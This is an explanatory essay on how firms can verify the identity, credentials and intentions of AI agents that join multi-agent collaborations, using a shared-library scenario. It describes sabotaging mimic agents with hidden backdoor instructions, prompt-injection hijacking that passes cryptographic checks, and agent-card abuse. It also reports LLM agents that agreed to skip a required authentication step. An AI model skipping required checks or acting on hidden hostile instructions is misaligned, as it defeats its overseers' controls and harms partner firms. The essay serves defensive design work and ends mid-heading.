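# Verifying the intentions and properties of AI agents that join multi-agent collaborations

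## What must be known about an agent before it is let in?

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools (a browser, a code editor, a payment account), observes what happened, and repeats. Software around the model, which they call the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the outcomes back to it. A system without this loop is not an agent by their definition, however good its answers are. Because each step depends on the result of the previous one, nobody can list in advance everything an agent will do.

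Companies and private users now run AI agents for programming, research and customer service, and agents with different owners have started to interact. When they work together, every participant has to decide whether to let an unfamiliar agent join. Verification means finding out enough about that agent to decide well. Part of this is ordinary identity checking. The harder part is working out what the agent will do once it joins, especially whether it will stick to the shared task when its owner would profit if it didn't.

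One model can run as thousands of agents at once. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, therefore distinguish an agent from an agent instance, which is one running copy with its own user, interaction history, memory and tools. They compare instances to computer processes, many of which may come from a single program. Instances of one model can behave differently, and so may deserve different treatment. For example, two instances may have identical model weights even though one has been told to repair faults in a program and the other has been told to repair faults and also add a backdoor.

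An instance's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and its counterparty is whoever it deals with. Chan and colleagues point out that agents are not legal entities. A harmed counterparty therefore has to look for a person or company behind the agent.

Admission is the decision to let an agent take part in joint work, with stated access and stated limits. It may grant only permission to read a shared document, or it may grant the power to change code, spend money or hand tasks to other agents. Even an agent with narrow access can usually influence the others, because they begin to read what it writes. Language models act on text, and an attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text in an agent's input that makes it follow someone else's instructions. Agents can also act on text they shouldn't trust when there is no attacker. Reid and colleagues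 list as a risk inside a single company that agents tend to assume requests from other agents have been authorised.

### Three settings

How much a participant needs to find out about other agents depends on who governs them. In an August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute sort deployments by the minimum governance that any two agents in them share.

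In the simplest setting, one organisation governs every agent, as when an insurer runs its own chain of claims-processing agents. The insurer trusts the agents because of their provenance, since it chose each one, set its instructions and can switch it off. Things still go wrong, mostly through misunderstandings and errors that pass from one agent to the next, but the insurer has authority over the whole system.

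Several organisations may instead share rules that they negotiate among themselves or accept from a mediator, such as a marketplace operator. Each still governs only its own agents. Reid and colleagues call this federated governance. They describe trust in it as mediated, because a participant relies on the agreement and whoever enforces it to cover what it cannot see in its partners' systems. The new dangers come from partners with diverging interests and opaque agents.

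No one governs the open internet as a whole. Participants can voluntarily adopt common standards, but they cannot count on a stranger having done so. Each party distrusts others by default and contains and checks every interaction. The report describes trust in this setting as "verified or absent".

A firm chooses its setting by what it deploys, but it can misjudge which setting it is in. Reid and colleagues give the example of a system built for human customers. If a customer sends an agent instead, an independently governed agent has joined the system, and the firm faces the risks of a shared or open environment with the controls of a private one. Deliberate cooperation between firms' agents is still uncommon. The companies they consulted in mid-2026 had many agents but seldom connected them by design, and kept public-facing agents on narrow tasks. Although this evidence covers only a selection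 of firms at one point in time, it does mean that much of the thinking about admission is ahead of practice and has to draw on older work on trust between strangers.

Admission matters most when an agent from the open environment asks to join a group with rules. Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, observes that whoever sets the boundary of a marketplace or consortium also decides who may enter, and can do so in private. Kroehl's company runs a credential system for agents and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but the observation does not depend on that system. A newcomer also has reason to ask whom it will be working with.

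### A fourth firm asks for access

Suppose three firms depend on the same software library for processing invoices, and each assigns an agent to maintain it. The agents fix faults, review one another's changes and release new versions. The firms have signed an agreement on who may change what, so the arrangement is federated. Then an agent from a fourth firm, which the other three do not know, reports a fault, offers a fix and asks for permission to change the code directly.

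The newcomer may be what it appears to be, in which case the three firms gain a useful contributor. It may instead be there to plant a flaw that lets its principal steal data from everyone who installs the next version. Or the fourth firm may be honest and its agent still dangerous, because the agent is careless or because an outsider can take control of it through text that the agent reads.

The fourth firm can prove a fair amount about its agent. A certifiable attribute is a fact about an agent that a third party can check and vouch for. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a study of payment systems for agents, illustrates the range by proposing that an agent's identity should link its operator, the network address where it answers, its model or software version, its authority to spend, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour. A credential, which is a signed statement that others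 can check for origin and tampering, can hold most of this information.

The three firms want to know whether the agent has the trust-warranting property, meaning the property that would make trust in it correct. Here, that is a settled disposition to keep the agreement even when the agent could gain by breaking it and nobody would notice. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, add that trust involves competence as well as willingness, and in the example the firms need both, together with some resistance to hijacking. None of these appears on the list of attributes. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), an empirical study of a public registry for agents, makes the same distinction for tools already in use. Decentralised identifiers establish who an agent is but not how it will behave, and web certificates authenticate domains, "not conduct". The padlock in a browser, for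 example, confirms that the visitor has reached the site named in the address bar, but a swindler who owns a domain can obtain one as easily as a bank can.

Attributes still bear on the decision indirectly. Chan and colleagues argue that counterparties could be more willing to deal with an agent backed by a legal entity, because they could seek redress more easily. If the fourth firm is a registered company with customers and assets, sabotage is less likely because the firm has something to lose. But this inference depends on the firm's incentives, so it doesn't cover a careless or hijacked agent.

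The property also depends on the task. The political theorist Russell Hardin treats trust as a three-part relation: A trusts B to do X. Cook, in *Trust in Society*, gives the example of someone who would trust a friend with the house mail and the cat but not the car. Similarly, the three firms might reasonably trust the newcomer to report faults but not to release a new version. They don't need to know whether the agent is trustworthy in general, and no one could establish that.

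### Signs and mimics

The economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta analysed this situation for human beings in "Trust in Signs" (2001), a chapter of the volume that Cook edited. They argue that the properties that warrant trust are almost never visible, so people infer honesty from signs such as a steady look, a uniform or a signature. As Cook summarises, this leaves the person deciding with two problems. The primary one is whether to trust another person to do a particular thing. The secondary one is whether to trust the signs, because anyone who would gain from being trusted has a motive to display them. A mimic is an untrustworthy party that displays the signs of a trustworthy one.

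One answer comes from signalling theory, a family of models from economics and biology. A sign is reliable when those who have the property it indicates can bear the burden of showing it and those who lack the property cannot. *Signalling theory*, an introduction by the Italian research group LABSS, advises observers to believe only acts that would-be fakers could not perform.

Suppose admission to the software project is worth 20 to an honest operator, who gets a better library, and 50 to a mimic, who gets stolen data. Each will show a sign if it costs them less than admission is worth to them. A sign therefore separates the two completely when it costs the honest operator less than 20 and the mimic more than 50.

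| What the newcomer's side offers | Cost to an honest operator | Cost to a mimic | Who offers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written promise to keep the rules | 0 | 0 | Both |
| A non-refundable entry fee of 30 | 30 | 30 | Only the mimic |
| A deposit of 100, lost if sabotage comes to light | 4 | 64 | Only the honest operator |

The deposit figures assume that tying up the money costs either side 4 and that the firms would discover sabotage six times in ten, so a mimic expects to lose a further 60. If they would discover it only four times in ten, the mimic's expected cost falls to 44, and it posts the deposit and joins. The deposit therefore keeps mimics out only if the firms are likely enough to discover sabotage.

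Charging a high entry fee is not enough to screen out dishonest agents. A fee of 30 drives away the honest operator, for whom admission is worth 20, but leaves the mimic, for whom it is worth 50, with a profit of 20. To admit the honest operator and keep out the mimic, an entry requirement here must cost the mimic more than it costs the honest operator.

The promise fails for a simpler reason. Honest and dishonest agents can both make it without effort, so hearing it leaves the three firms as uncertain as before. Many of the signs that people rely on heavily to judge each other are just as uninformative when the agent is software. A human impostor has to practise an accent or learn a trade's vocabulary, and may slip, but a program can easily copy another agent's self-description word for word, along with its tone, its habit of explaining its reasoning and its professed concern for security.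 It can also run the same model as an honest agent, with one private instruction added. Both agents will then reply courteously, write careful comments in their code and refuse plainly harmful requests, because the same model produces this behaviour.

The cost condition has a large exception in human life. The essay *Cheap signaling* gives the example of someone saying "I'm an accountant". Anybody can say this, yet people mostly believe it, because the social consequences of being caught deter most liars. Honest speakers lose nothing, since the penalty comes only after a lie is discovered. *An illicit theory of costly signaling* argues that this deterrent fails when the gain from lying is very large, when lies are hard to detect, or when the liar does not depend on the goodwill of those deceived. The first two conditions hold for a hidden flaw in widely used software, and the third holds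 for an agent using a throwaway name. A promise from the fourth firm's agent is therefore credible only to the extent that the firms can discover that it was broken and hold whoever broke it accountable.

### How sure is sure enough?

No sign is perfect, so the three firms will end up with a probability and must decide whether it is high enough. Call it *p*, the probability that the newcomer is good. Admitting a good agent brings a gain *G*, admitting a bad one brings a loss *L*, and refusing brings nothing either way. Admission then yields *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. That is greater than zero when *pG* exceeds (1 − *p*)*L*, or, with the terms in *p* collected on one side, when

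*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose a good fourth agent would save the firms $10,000 and a planted flaw would cost them $490,000. The firms should then admit an agent only if the probability that it is good is above 98% (490/500), because one bad agent would cancel the gains from 49 good ones. An agent with a 90% chance of being good should stay outside, since admitting it would bring an average gain of $9,000 and an average loss of $49,000.

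The formula simplifies the decision by treating every agent as either good or bad and considering only average outcomes. Firms that could not survive a loss of 490 should require more than 98% confidence. Refusing an agent may also do harm if the library is short of maintainers. Still, the formula shows that the required confidence depends on the ratio of loss to gain, which the firms can change. If they cut the possible loss to 90, the threshold drops to 90%, and if they cut it to 10, the threshold drops to 50%. An exposure limit, which caps the harm an admitted agent could do, can therefore matter as much as better evidence.

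The firms can also calculate how strong a sign has to be. If 80% of unknown agents that make such requests are good, the starting odds are 4 to 1. To be 98% sure that an agent is good, the firms need odds of 49 to 1, so the evidence has to multiply the odds by a little over 12. If every good agent can show the sign, it must be one that at most about 8% of bad agents can show. If the starting odds are even, the limit is about 2%. Statements that good and bad agents make equally often don't change the odds, however many the newcomer supplies. The 80% is the least certain number in the calculation, because nobody has counted how many agents are good when the kind of participant is new.

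The share of bad agents can also change. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models it as the outcome of a game in which the amount of mimicry and the effort put into detecting it depend on each other. In a simplified version using the figures above, a check costs the firms 5 and catches 80% of bad agents. Checking is worth the cost only if the share of bad agents, times 0.8, times 490, exceeds 5, which happens at about 1.3%. Below that level, the firms stop checking and mimicry becomes attractive again. Above it, they check everyone and mimics stay away. The share therefore settles near 1.3%, and if the possible loss doubled, it would settle near half that. This explains the paper's surprising result that the rate of mimicry depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics, not on how much the mimics want to get through. With moderately accurate detection, mimicry can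 be rare even when the stakes are very high.

The result offers only limited reassurance about software agents, because it requires that mimics lose something when a check exposes them. Someone who can relaunch a rejected agent under a new name loses almost nothing. If the check catches 80% of mimics, that person needs five attempts on average to get one through. Requiring names that take money or effort to acquire, or that can be traced to a principal, would restore part of the deterrent.

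Hu and Rong identify six grounds on which one agent can trust another. A brief is a checkable credential, typically a third party's signed endorsement. A claim is the agent's own description of itself, and a proof is cryptographic evidence that certain software ran or that a computation was correct. Stake is money that the agent's side forfeits for misconduct, reputation is the accumulated feedback of earlier partners, and constraint is a technical limit on what the agent can do. Claims are easy to fake. Briefs depend on the issuer and can remain in force after the good behaviour they attest to has ended. An agent can build a reputation on small jobs and exploit it on a large one, and stake does not stop a saboteur who is willing to lose the money. Hu and Rong call constraint a substitute for trust rather than a measure of it, because in the terms of the inequality it lowers *L* and leaves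 *p* unchanged. They conclude from a comparison of designs, not from experiments, that no single ground is enough, and they would require both proof and stake before any high-impact action. Even proof, the most exacting of the six, does not address the three firms' greatest worry, since an agent can correctly prove that it carried out a harmful policy.

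## What is an AI agent's intention, and can anyone else check it?

The three firms that share the invoice library want to know what the fourth firm's agent intends. Before they can ask for evidence, they have to decide what "intention" means for a program. Philosophers and computer scientists have offered at least three accounts that could apply, and each requires different evidence.

### A plan, a pattern or a cause

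The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), treats an intention as a commitment to a plan. Someone who intends to fly to Sydney on Friday, rather than just wishing to be there, stops reconsidering every morning whether to go, works out how to reach the airport, and turns down a dinner in London that evening.

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque put this idea into formal logic in "Intention Is Choice with Commitment" (1990). On their account, an agent has a persistent goal when it wants something to become true, believes it isn't true yet, and keeps the goal until it believes the thing has happened or never can. In a looser version, the agent can also drop the goal once the reason for it no longer holds. Roughly, an agent intends an action when it has a persistent goal of knowingly doing it.

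To verify an intention in this sense, the three firms would have to establish that the newcomer has the plan and would keep to it under pressure. An agent built on a language model often writes out its plan, which the firms could ask to see. But the agent may not follow what it wrote, and a single new message can make it abandon the plan.

Daniel Dennett's account, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), requires much less. An observer assumes that a system is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. People play against chess computers this way, without knowing anything about the code. If the predictions succeed reliably, Dennett holds, the system really does have those beliefs and goals, and there is no deeper fact to find. Any outsider can therefore try to verify an agent's intentions by predicting its behaviour. But the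 same record of behaviour can fit two patterns. An agent that simply repairs faults and one that repairs faults until it can release new versions, then plants a flaw, behave identically until they have permission to release.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a causal definition of intention that offers a way to separate such patterns. An agent intends an outcome if another action would have suited it just as well, had that action been certain to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. By this definition, he intends to get the money but does not intend to destroy the car.

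Some invented numbers show how the definition works. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to Bob and losing the garage costs him 30, so that the fire yields 70 and leaving the garage alone yields nothing. Write *U*(*a*) for what an action is worth to the agent, and *U*(*b* | *o*) for what an alternative would be worth if the outcome *o* were certain anyway. The agent intended *o* if, for some alternative *b*,

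*U*(*a*) ≤ *U*(*b* | *o*).

If Bob gets the payout whatever he does, leaving the garage alone yields 100, more than the 70 he gets by lighting the fire. He would not light it, so he intended to collect the money. If Alice's car will be destroyed whatever he does, leaving the garage alone still yields nothing. He would light the fire anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

The full definition also covers people who act for several reasons. A donor may give to charity to help others, to look generous and to save tax, even though none of these reasons would have been enough alone. Ward and colleagues count all three as intended. They also require the set of reasons to be as small as possible, which excludes side effects such as receiving the charity's newsletter.

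Observers can't directly see an AI agent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test in which the observer guarantees an outcome in advance and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They apply it to an agent that other researchers had trained to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far end. With the coin placed directly in front of it, the agent still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for its route. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course.

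The test also gave a sensible result for the language model GPT-4. A user with a suspected heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin, and it told the user to call for help. Once the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. According to the test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical attention.

The test worked less well in another exchange. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. The model may not have recognised what the text was about until the extra sentence named the explosive, or the sentence may have led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. The change in behaviour doesn't show which explanation is right. They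 prove that the behavioural test matches the agent's own reasons only when the agent makes the best choice under every such change and switches only when switching is strictly better. They argue from a handful of illustrative conversations that GPT-4 comes close to meeting this assumption, but concede that it is unclear how far language models meet it.

The three firms could try the test themselves by repairing the reported fault and telling the newcomer they had done so. If the newcomer's agent still presses for permission to change the code, getting the fault repaired was not its only reason for asking. The other reason may be innocent, such as making the next repair quicker. A mimic that recognises the test can also withdraw its request and ask again a month later. The definition also excludes, by design, harm that an agent foresees and accepts without wanting it. Alice lost her car whether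 or not the loss was intended, and a partner choosing whom to work with has as much reason to care about such harm as about sabotage.

### Two agents with the same record

Joint work needs more than a set of agents that each intend to do their own part. Suppose that two of the agents on the library, A and B, each repair ten faults a week, review code promptly and meet every deadline. Their logs look the same until a bad update breaks another firm's build system just before a release, when A sets its own work aside to help and B does not.

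Bratman described the difference in "Shared Cooperative Activity" (1992). For an activity to be cooperative, he requires participants to respond to one another's intentions and actions, to be committed to the joint activity, and to be committed to supporting one another's parts in it. He imagines two people who both intend to sing a duet and who keep time with each other, although neither would help if the other stumbled. By his definition, they are singing together but not cooperating. Agent B is like one of these singers.

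"Teamwork" (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) concentrates on how joint work ends. A team member may privately discover that the shared goal is already achieved, impossible or no longer worth pursuing. If it stops without telling the others, they go on working for nothing. In the paper's account of joint intention, the member therefore takes on a new goal of making the discovery known to everyone. If agent A finds that the planned release cannot run on one firm's servers, it has to tell the others before it turns to something else.

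The duty to report can be partly checked, because messages leave a record. Silence is harder to interpret, since an agent that reports nothing may have found nothing. The commitment to help can be observed only when a partner is in trouble, or when the firms stage trouble that the agent believes is real. Both accounts also require the participants to know of one another's commitments. Agents from different firms have to learn of these commitments largely from messages, so it matters what a message commits its sender to.

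### The dispute over agent languages

Researchers argued about that question in the 1990s, when they tried to give software agents a common language. They started from speech act theory, which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle developed. The overview *Social Aspects* explains the theory's central idea that to say something is to perform an action, typically one intended to bring about some mental state in the listener. Informing, requesting and promising are different actions because the speaker intends a different effect with each.

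KQML, an early agent language from a US Department of Defense research programme, gave agents message types for telling and asking, but its loose definitions let incompatible dialects multiply. France Télécom's Arcol was stricter. An Arcol agent could inform another of a fact only if it believed the fact, believed that the other did not already believe it, and intended the other to come to believe it. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, adopted most of this approach in its draft standard. Researchers call such definitions mentalist because they define a message by what is in the sender's mind.

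This can work well when all the agents come from a single developer, who can build them to be sincere and cooperative. The agents can then reason about why another one said what it did. But when agents belong to strangers, they can't presume that an agent haggling over a price is sincere. That agent may also try to close the deal by repeating "so the price is $5", which Arcol's rule forbids because the other side already believes it.

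In 1998 the computer scientists Munindar Singh and Michael Wooldridge raised the more basic objection that nobody outside an agent could tell whether it was obeying the standard. Suppose an agent announces that a patch passes all its tests. Under a mentalist definition, the agent complies only if it believes this. But most programs have no component labelled "beliefs", and even two programs whose lists of beliefs match may act so differently that an observer could not say whether they believe the same things. If the observer takes the developer's word, any developer can make an agent compliant by saying so in its documentation. Such a standard also gives no way to decide which agent was at fault when an interaction goes wrong.

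Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, concluded that definitions based only on beliefs and intentions do not suit most applications, because outsiders have no uniform way to determine the mental states of independently built agents. Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, formalized the objection by asking whether an independent observer, given a program and a language with defined meanings, can determine if the program respects those meanings whenever it communicates. He applied this test to several example frameworks and described the options for language designers.

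One option is to keep defining messages in terms of beliefs and intentions, but only for agents whose programs represent them explicitly. In *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, Vieira, Moreira and colleagues accept that there is no general way to attribute beliefs and intentions to an arbitrary agent. They instead give precise meanings to messages between agents written in AgentSpeak, a programming language in which beliefs and plans are explicit parts of the program. Anyone who can inspect such an agent can look up what it believes. This answers the objection only if all the developers adopt AgentSpeak and open their programs to one another, and developers who are strangers may be reluctant to do so.

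Singh instead defined messages by public commitments, which record who owes what to whom and on what condition. For example, the newcomer might commit to the three firms that, if they accept its patch, it will repair any new fault the patch causes, and do so within 48 hours. If they accept the patch on Monday, report a new fault on Tuesday morning and have no repair by Thursday evening, the newcomer has broken its commitment. Anyone with the log can check this without inspecting the newcomer's program. Assertions work in much the same way. An agent that announces that a patch passes its tests is answerable for that statement, whatever it privately believed. Auctions follow the same principle, since a bidder owes the price even if she raised her hand by mistake.

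Open systems gain a lot from this change because developers can build agents however they like, insincere agents can take part under the same rules as sincere ones, and disputes can be settled. The commitment to help a partner in trouble also becomes partly checkable if the firms write it down as a duty to respond within an hour when someone's build fails.

But a commitment doesn't reveal the agent's reasons for making it. If the patch fails its tests, the log shows the same breach whether the newcomer lied or made a mistake, although the firms would want to treat a liar very differently from a careless contributor. Commitments also cover only what somebody thought to write down, so agent B would meet its duty to respond within the hour but do nothing in any emergency that the list left out. Some breaches stay hidden. If the newcomer publicly commits to adding no secret flaws and then breaks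 its word, the firms may not find out for a year.

The most serious problem is that an agent can keep its commitments and still have hostile aims. A saboteur that needs permission to release new versions has good reason to answer on time, make the repairs it promised and tell the truth about its tests. Its behaviour would satisfy the social definition of every message it sent.

FIPA's standards never spread across the open web. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) attributes this mainly to the agents of the time, which couldn't reason generally enough to make complex standards worth adopting. The standards' failure therefore doesn't show that Singh was right. But his objection applies at least as strongly to agents built on language models, which have no explicit list of beliefs to check.

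### Four things that people call intent

Vendors and standards bodies now speak of verifying an agent's "intent", but they use the word for at least four different things. Evidence about one can be worthless as evidence about another.

| What "intent" refers to | An example from the library project | What would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | An engineer at the fourth firm told the agent to repair a fault in how the library reads dates | A record of the instruction that the engineer has signed |
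| The operator's purpose | The fourth firm wants a better library, or wants its rivals' invoices | The firm's business, incentives and history |
| The model's trained disposition | The underlying model tends to keep agreements, or to cut corners when nobody is checking | The conduct of many instances in many situations, or a study of the model itself |
| The agent's plan at this moment | This instance is about to edit the payment code | What the instance has just read and written, and what it does next |

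Any one of these can be faulty while the others are sound. For example, an honest engineer at a dishonest firm can sign a truthful instruction, and prompt injection can lead a well-behaved model at an honest firm to adopt a hostile plan.

Payments are the clearest example of verifying an instruction. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to let agents make purchases that merchants and banks could check. One of its design principles is "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action". In version 0.1, a user who would be absent at the time of purchase signed an Intent Mandate, usually with a key held in their device's hardware. The mandate could list the parties, the permitted means of payment, the kind of product wanted and an expiry time. It could also include a "prompt playback", the agent's restatement of what the user had asked for.

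In one of the protocol's examples, a user wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. A merchant's software can easily check the number of tickets, the price and the expiry time. It can check "close to the main stage" only if someone has turned the phrase into, say, a list of seating blocks. The playback that the user signs is the agent's understanding of the request, so a user who skims it may approve a misunderstanding.

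Version 0.2, released in April 2026, dropped the name "Intent Mandate". It has a checkout mandate and a payment mandate, each with an open and a closed form. According to the AP2 overview, the open checkout mandate captures the user's constraints and goals before the agent has chosen particular goods. The user approves the open mandates on a screen that no language model controls. The mandates include the agent's cryptographic key so that another agent cannot use them. Later the agent signs a closed mandate for a specific purchase, and the merchant and payment companies check it against the user's limits. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires anyone who adds a new type of constraint to supply a method for evaluating it, which in practice limits constraints to conditions that software can test.

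The same specification treats any agent run by a language model as a potential attacker. It is meant to hold the agent to the user's limits whatever the agent is trying to do. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a mandate as auditable proof of a user's instructions, which is more accurate than calling it proof of intent. Within a $1,000 limit, an agent could steer the user to whichever seller pays its operator a commission, and every signature would still be valid. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of version 0.2, confirms that valid signatures do not ensure that a purchase reflects the user's wishes if someone has manipulated what the agent saw beforehand.

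### The semantic intent gap

In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed about 80 sources on how to identify AI agents and found five problems that no current technology or regulation solves. They call the most fundamental one the semantic intent gap. They argue that it stems from a category error, the assumption that a cryptographically correct proof shows that an agent's purpose is legitimate.

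Their example is an agent whose reasoning an attacker has hijacked through prompt injection. It runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can prove which code it is running. The environment runs the hijacked agent as usual because the agent's code has not changed. The agent also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The proof correctly shows that the agent had permission to use the database it is now stealing from. Every check passes because none examines why the agent acted.

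Otsuka and colleagues consider two technologies that come closer. Behavioural contracts attach rules to an agent's identity and can stop it when it breaks one, but an agent that pursues a bad objective while following every rule still passes. The other technology derives an identity signal from a model's internal states. It can show that those states belong to the expected model, but it can't rule out that someone has corrupted the reasoning. Otsuka and colleagues leave open whether anyone could ever prove intent cryptographically, and suggest that formal verification may reach its limit here and human governance may have to take over. Their recommendations include having people review the decisions where an agent's purpose matters most.

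Otsuka and colleagues base this argument on a survey of existing tools and don't claim to have proved that the gap can never close. They also treat two of the objects in the table as one. The hijacked agent has a bad plan at this moment, while the agent that obeys every rule in pursuit of a bad objective may have a bad disposition or a bad operator, and a remedy for one problem may not fix the other. The theft in their example is also an action, so a rule against sending customer records outside the company could stop it without any insight into the agent's reasons.

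A natural reply is that a collaboration needs only predictable conduct. Merchants ask for payment in advance instead of verifying their customers' motives, and a bank that checks a signature doesn't care why the customer wants the money. On this view, the three firms should list the actions that could hurt them, find out how likely the newcomer is to take each one, and ignore its intentions. Dennett would add that knowing an agent's intentions just means being able to predict its behavior successfully.

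The reply is right about transactions with a short list of possible harms. But it is less of an alternative to verifying intentions than it seems, because the firms need predictions about situations that haven't arisen. Agents A and B were equally predictable on ordinary working days. To predict what each would do on the night the build failed, the firms had to know which of them would help, and Bratman's commitment to mutual support is a commitment to give such help. Ward and colleagues' causal account has the same implication, because their behavioural test defines an intention by how an agent's conduct would change if circumstances did. Someone who could predict the agent's conduct across every relevant change would already know everything the test could reveal.

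The remaining disagreement is about how wide a range of circumstances the predictions have to cover. That depends on the task, as trust does. The firms need to predict very little about an agent that only reports faults. But if an agent releases new versions overnight with nobody watching, they have to predict what it would do in emergencies no one has listed, including any in which it would gain from sabotage.

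## What can a credential prove about an AI agent?

The three firms can't observe what the fourth firm's agent would do in an emergency that hasn't happened, but they can examine its credentials before letting it in. Suppose the agent presents a credential in which an auditing company states that it belongs to the fourth firm and runs a particular language model.

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of such a check. The operator first gives its agent an identifier, a unique string that anyone can generate without applying to a central registry. The operator also generates a pair of mathematically linked keys. The agent keeps the private key secret and signs messages with it. The operator publishes the public key in a short document on a blockchain so that anyone can confirm those signatures. A separate administrative key controls changes to that document, so a thief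 who steals the agent's private key cannot take over the identifier.

Next the agent asks an issuer, here the auditor, to vouch for it. In the prototype's design, the issuer gets a signed statement from the operator claiming the agent as its own, sends test queries to the tools the agent claims to have, and runs standard benchmarks. To confirm which model the agent uses, the issuer sends a fresh prompt and checks the reply for a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies the model's text. The issuer then signs a credential that lists what it found.

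When the agent asks to join the library project, the three firms' software takes these steps:

1. It sends the agent a random number that it has never used before.
2. The agent returns its credential together with the number and signs both with its private key.
3. The software looks up the agent's identifier, fetches the public key and checks the signature. Because the number is new, a valid signature shows that the presenter holds the private key now and isn't replaying an old reply.
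4. It confirms that the auditor is on the firms' own list of trusted issuers and that the auditor's signature is intact.
5. It confirms that the credential names this agent's identifier, since the newcomer could otherwise present one that it had copied from another agent.
6. It checks that the credential has not expired and that the auditor has not revoked it.

Xu and colleagues' procedure ends with a check of the expiry date. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that tokens state the conditions under which they are valid, such as an expiry time or an address where anyone can ask whether the token has been revoked. If the auditor discovers in March that a one-year credential issued in January was a mistake, a firm that checks only the expiry date will keep accepting it until the following January.

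In Xu and colleagues' tests, registering an identifier took about 15 seconds and would have cost $0.88 at average Ethereum prices for the year to November 2025. Authentication took about 6.5 seconds, most of it spent waiting for the blockchain.

A successful check establishes that the presenter controls a certain key and that the auditor made a certain statement about the key's holder. That statement may be false. Xu and colleagues prove that an attacker has almost no chance of forging an identity, but their proof assumes that operators and issuers act correctly.

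The firms should also consider what software runs the check. In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025) let language models carry out a similar procedure from written instructions. Some agents forgot data they had already received, and others kept waiting for messages that never came. Several agents changed credentials while passing them on, for example by misspelling a field, which made the signatures invalid. In one run, two agents agreed that only one of them needed to authenticate, although their instructions required both to do so. The researchers now plan to handle credentials in deterministic code.

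### What each kind of claim ties together

Agents can present several kinds of evidence, which run roughly from easiest to hardest to fake. They concern different things, so a stronger kind doesn't always replace a weaker one.

A self-description is the easiest credential to fake. In Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for messages between agents, each agent publishes an agent card that lists its skills and how to reach it. A signature on the card can show that nobody has altered it, but Otsuka and colleagues note that A2A leaves decisions about identity and permission to other protocols. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis by the security company Trustwave SpiderLabs, which found that a malicious agent could use its card to win most tasks without faking its identity. In the library project, if another agent assigns reviews by reading cards, the newcomer could get all of them by advertising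 itself as the best available reviewer of payment code.

A verifiable credential, in the format of the web standards body W3C, ties an issuer's statement to an agent's identifier and to the issuer's key. In Xu and colleagues' sample credential, the statement is a score of 0.785 on AgentBench, a test of planning and tool use, with the test version and a link to the full report. The three firms can check that this issuer attributed this score to this identifier, but the credential doesn't show whether the agent behind the identifier is still the one that took the test.

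Many credentials cover only one aspect of an agent, as a web certificate covers only a domain name. In *InterSAGE*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose an identity card with separate signatures for the developer, the code package, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs. An attacker who broke into the operator's systems could then not pass off different code as the developer's. The paper presents a design without benchmarks, so nobody yet knows how much overhead it would add in use.

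A credential can also prove whose permission the agent has. South and colleagues build on the tokens that websites already use for logging in. One token identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The user then signs a delegation token that refers to both and lists what the agent may do. If an engineer at the fourth firm delegates the date-handling module to the agent, the other three firms can confirm that the engineer did so and refuse any changes the agent makes to other modules.

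South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as files and services, from limits on tasks. Ordinary software can reliably enforce resource limits. A task limit such as "only repair faults" is much harder to enforce, because task limits usually have to be written in natural language, which South and colleagues consider too ambiguous to use alone for security.

Delegation also becomes harder to trace when agents pass tasks to other agents. Each step should narrow the permissions, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several steps. Tracing delegation also requires agents to have their own identities. In a survey they cite, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having one, while 45.6% ran them on shared access keys. When ten agents share a key, a counterparty can't tell which of them it is dealing with.

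A workload identity is a credential for a running program. SPIFFE, a standard common in cloud computing, issues a short-lived certificate to a process after checking its properties. It can distinguish thousands of simultaneous copies of a program by where they run. But Otsuka and colleagues stress that SPIFFE authenticates the container, not its content. The certificate would show that the newcomer's messages come from the fourth firm's own servers, but not what the agent there will do next.

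### Attesting the software

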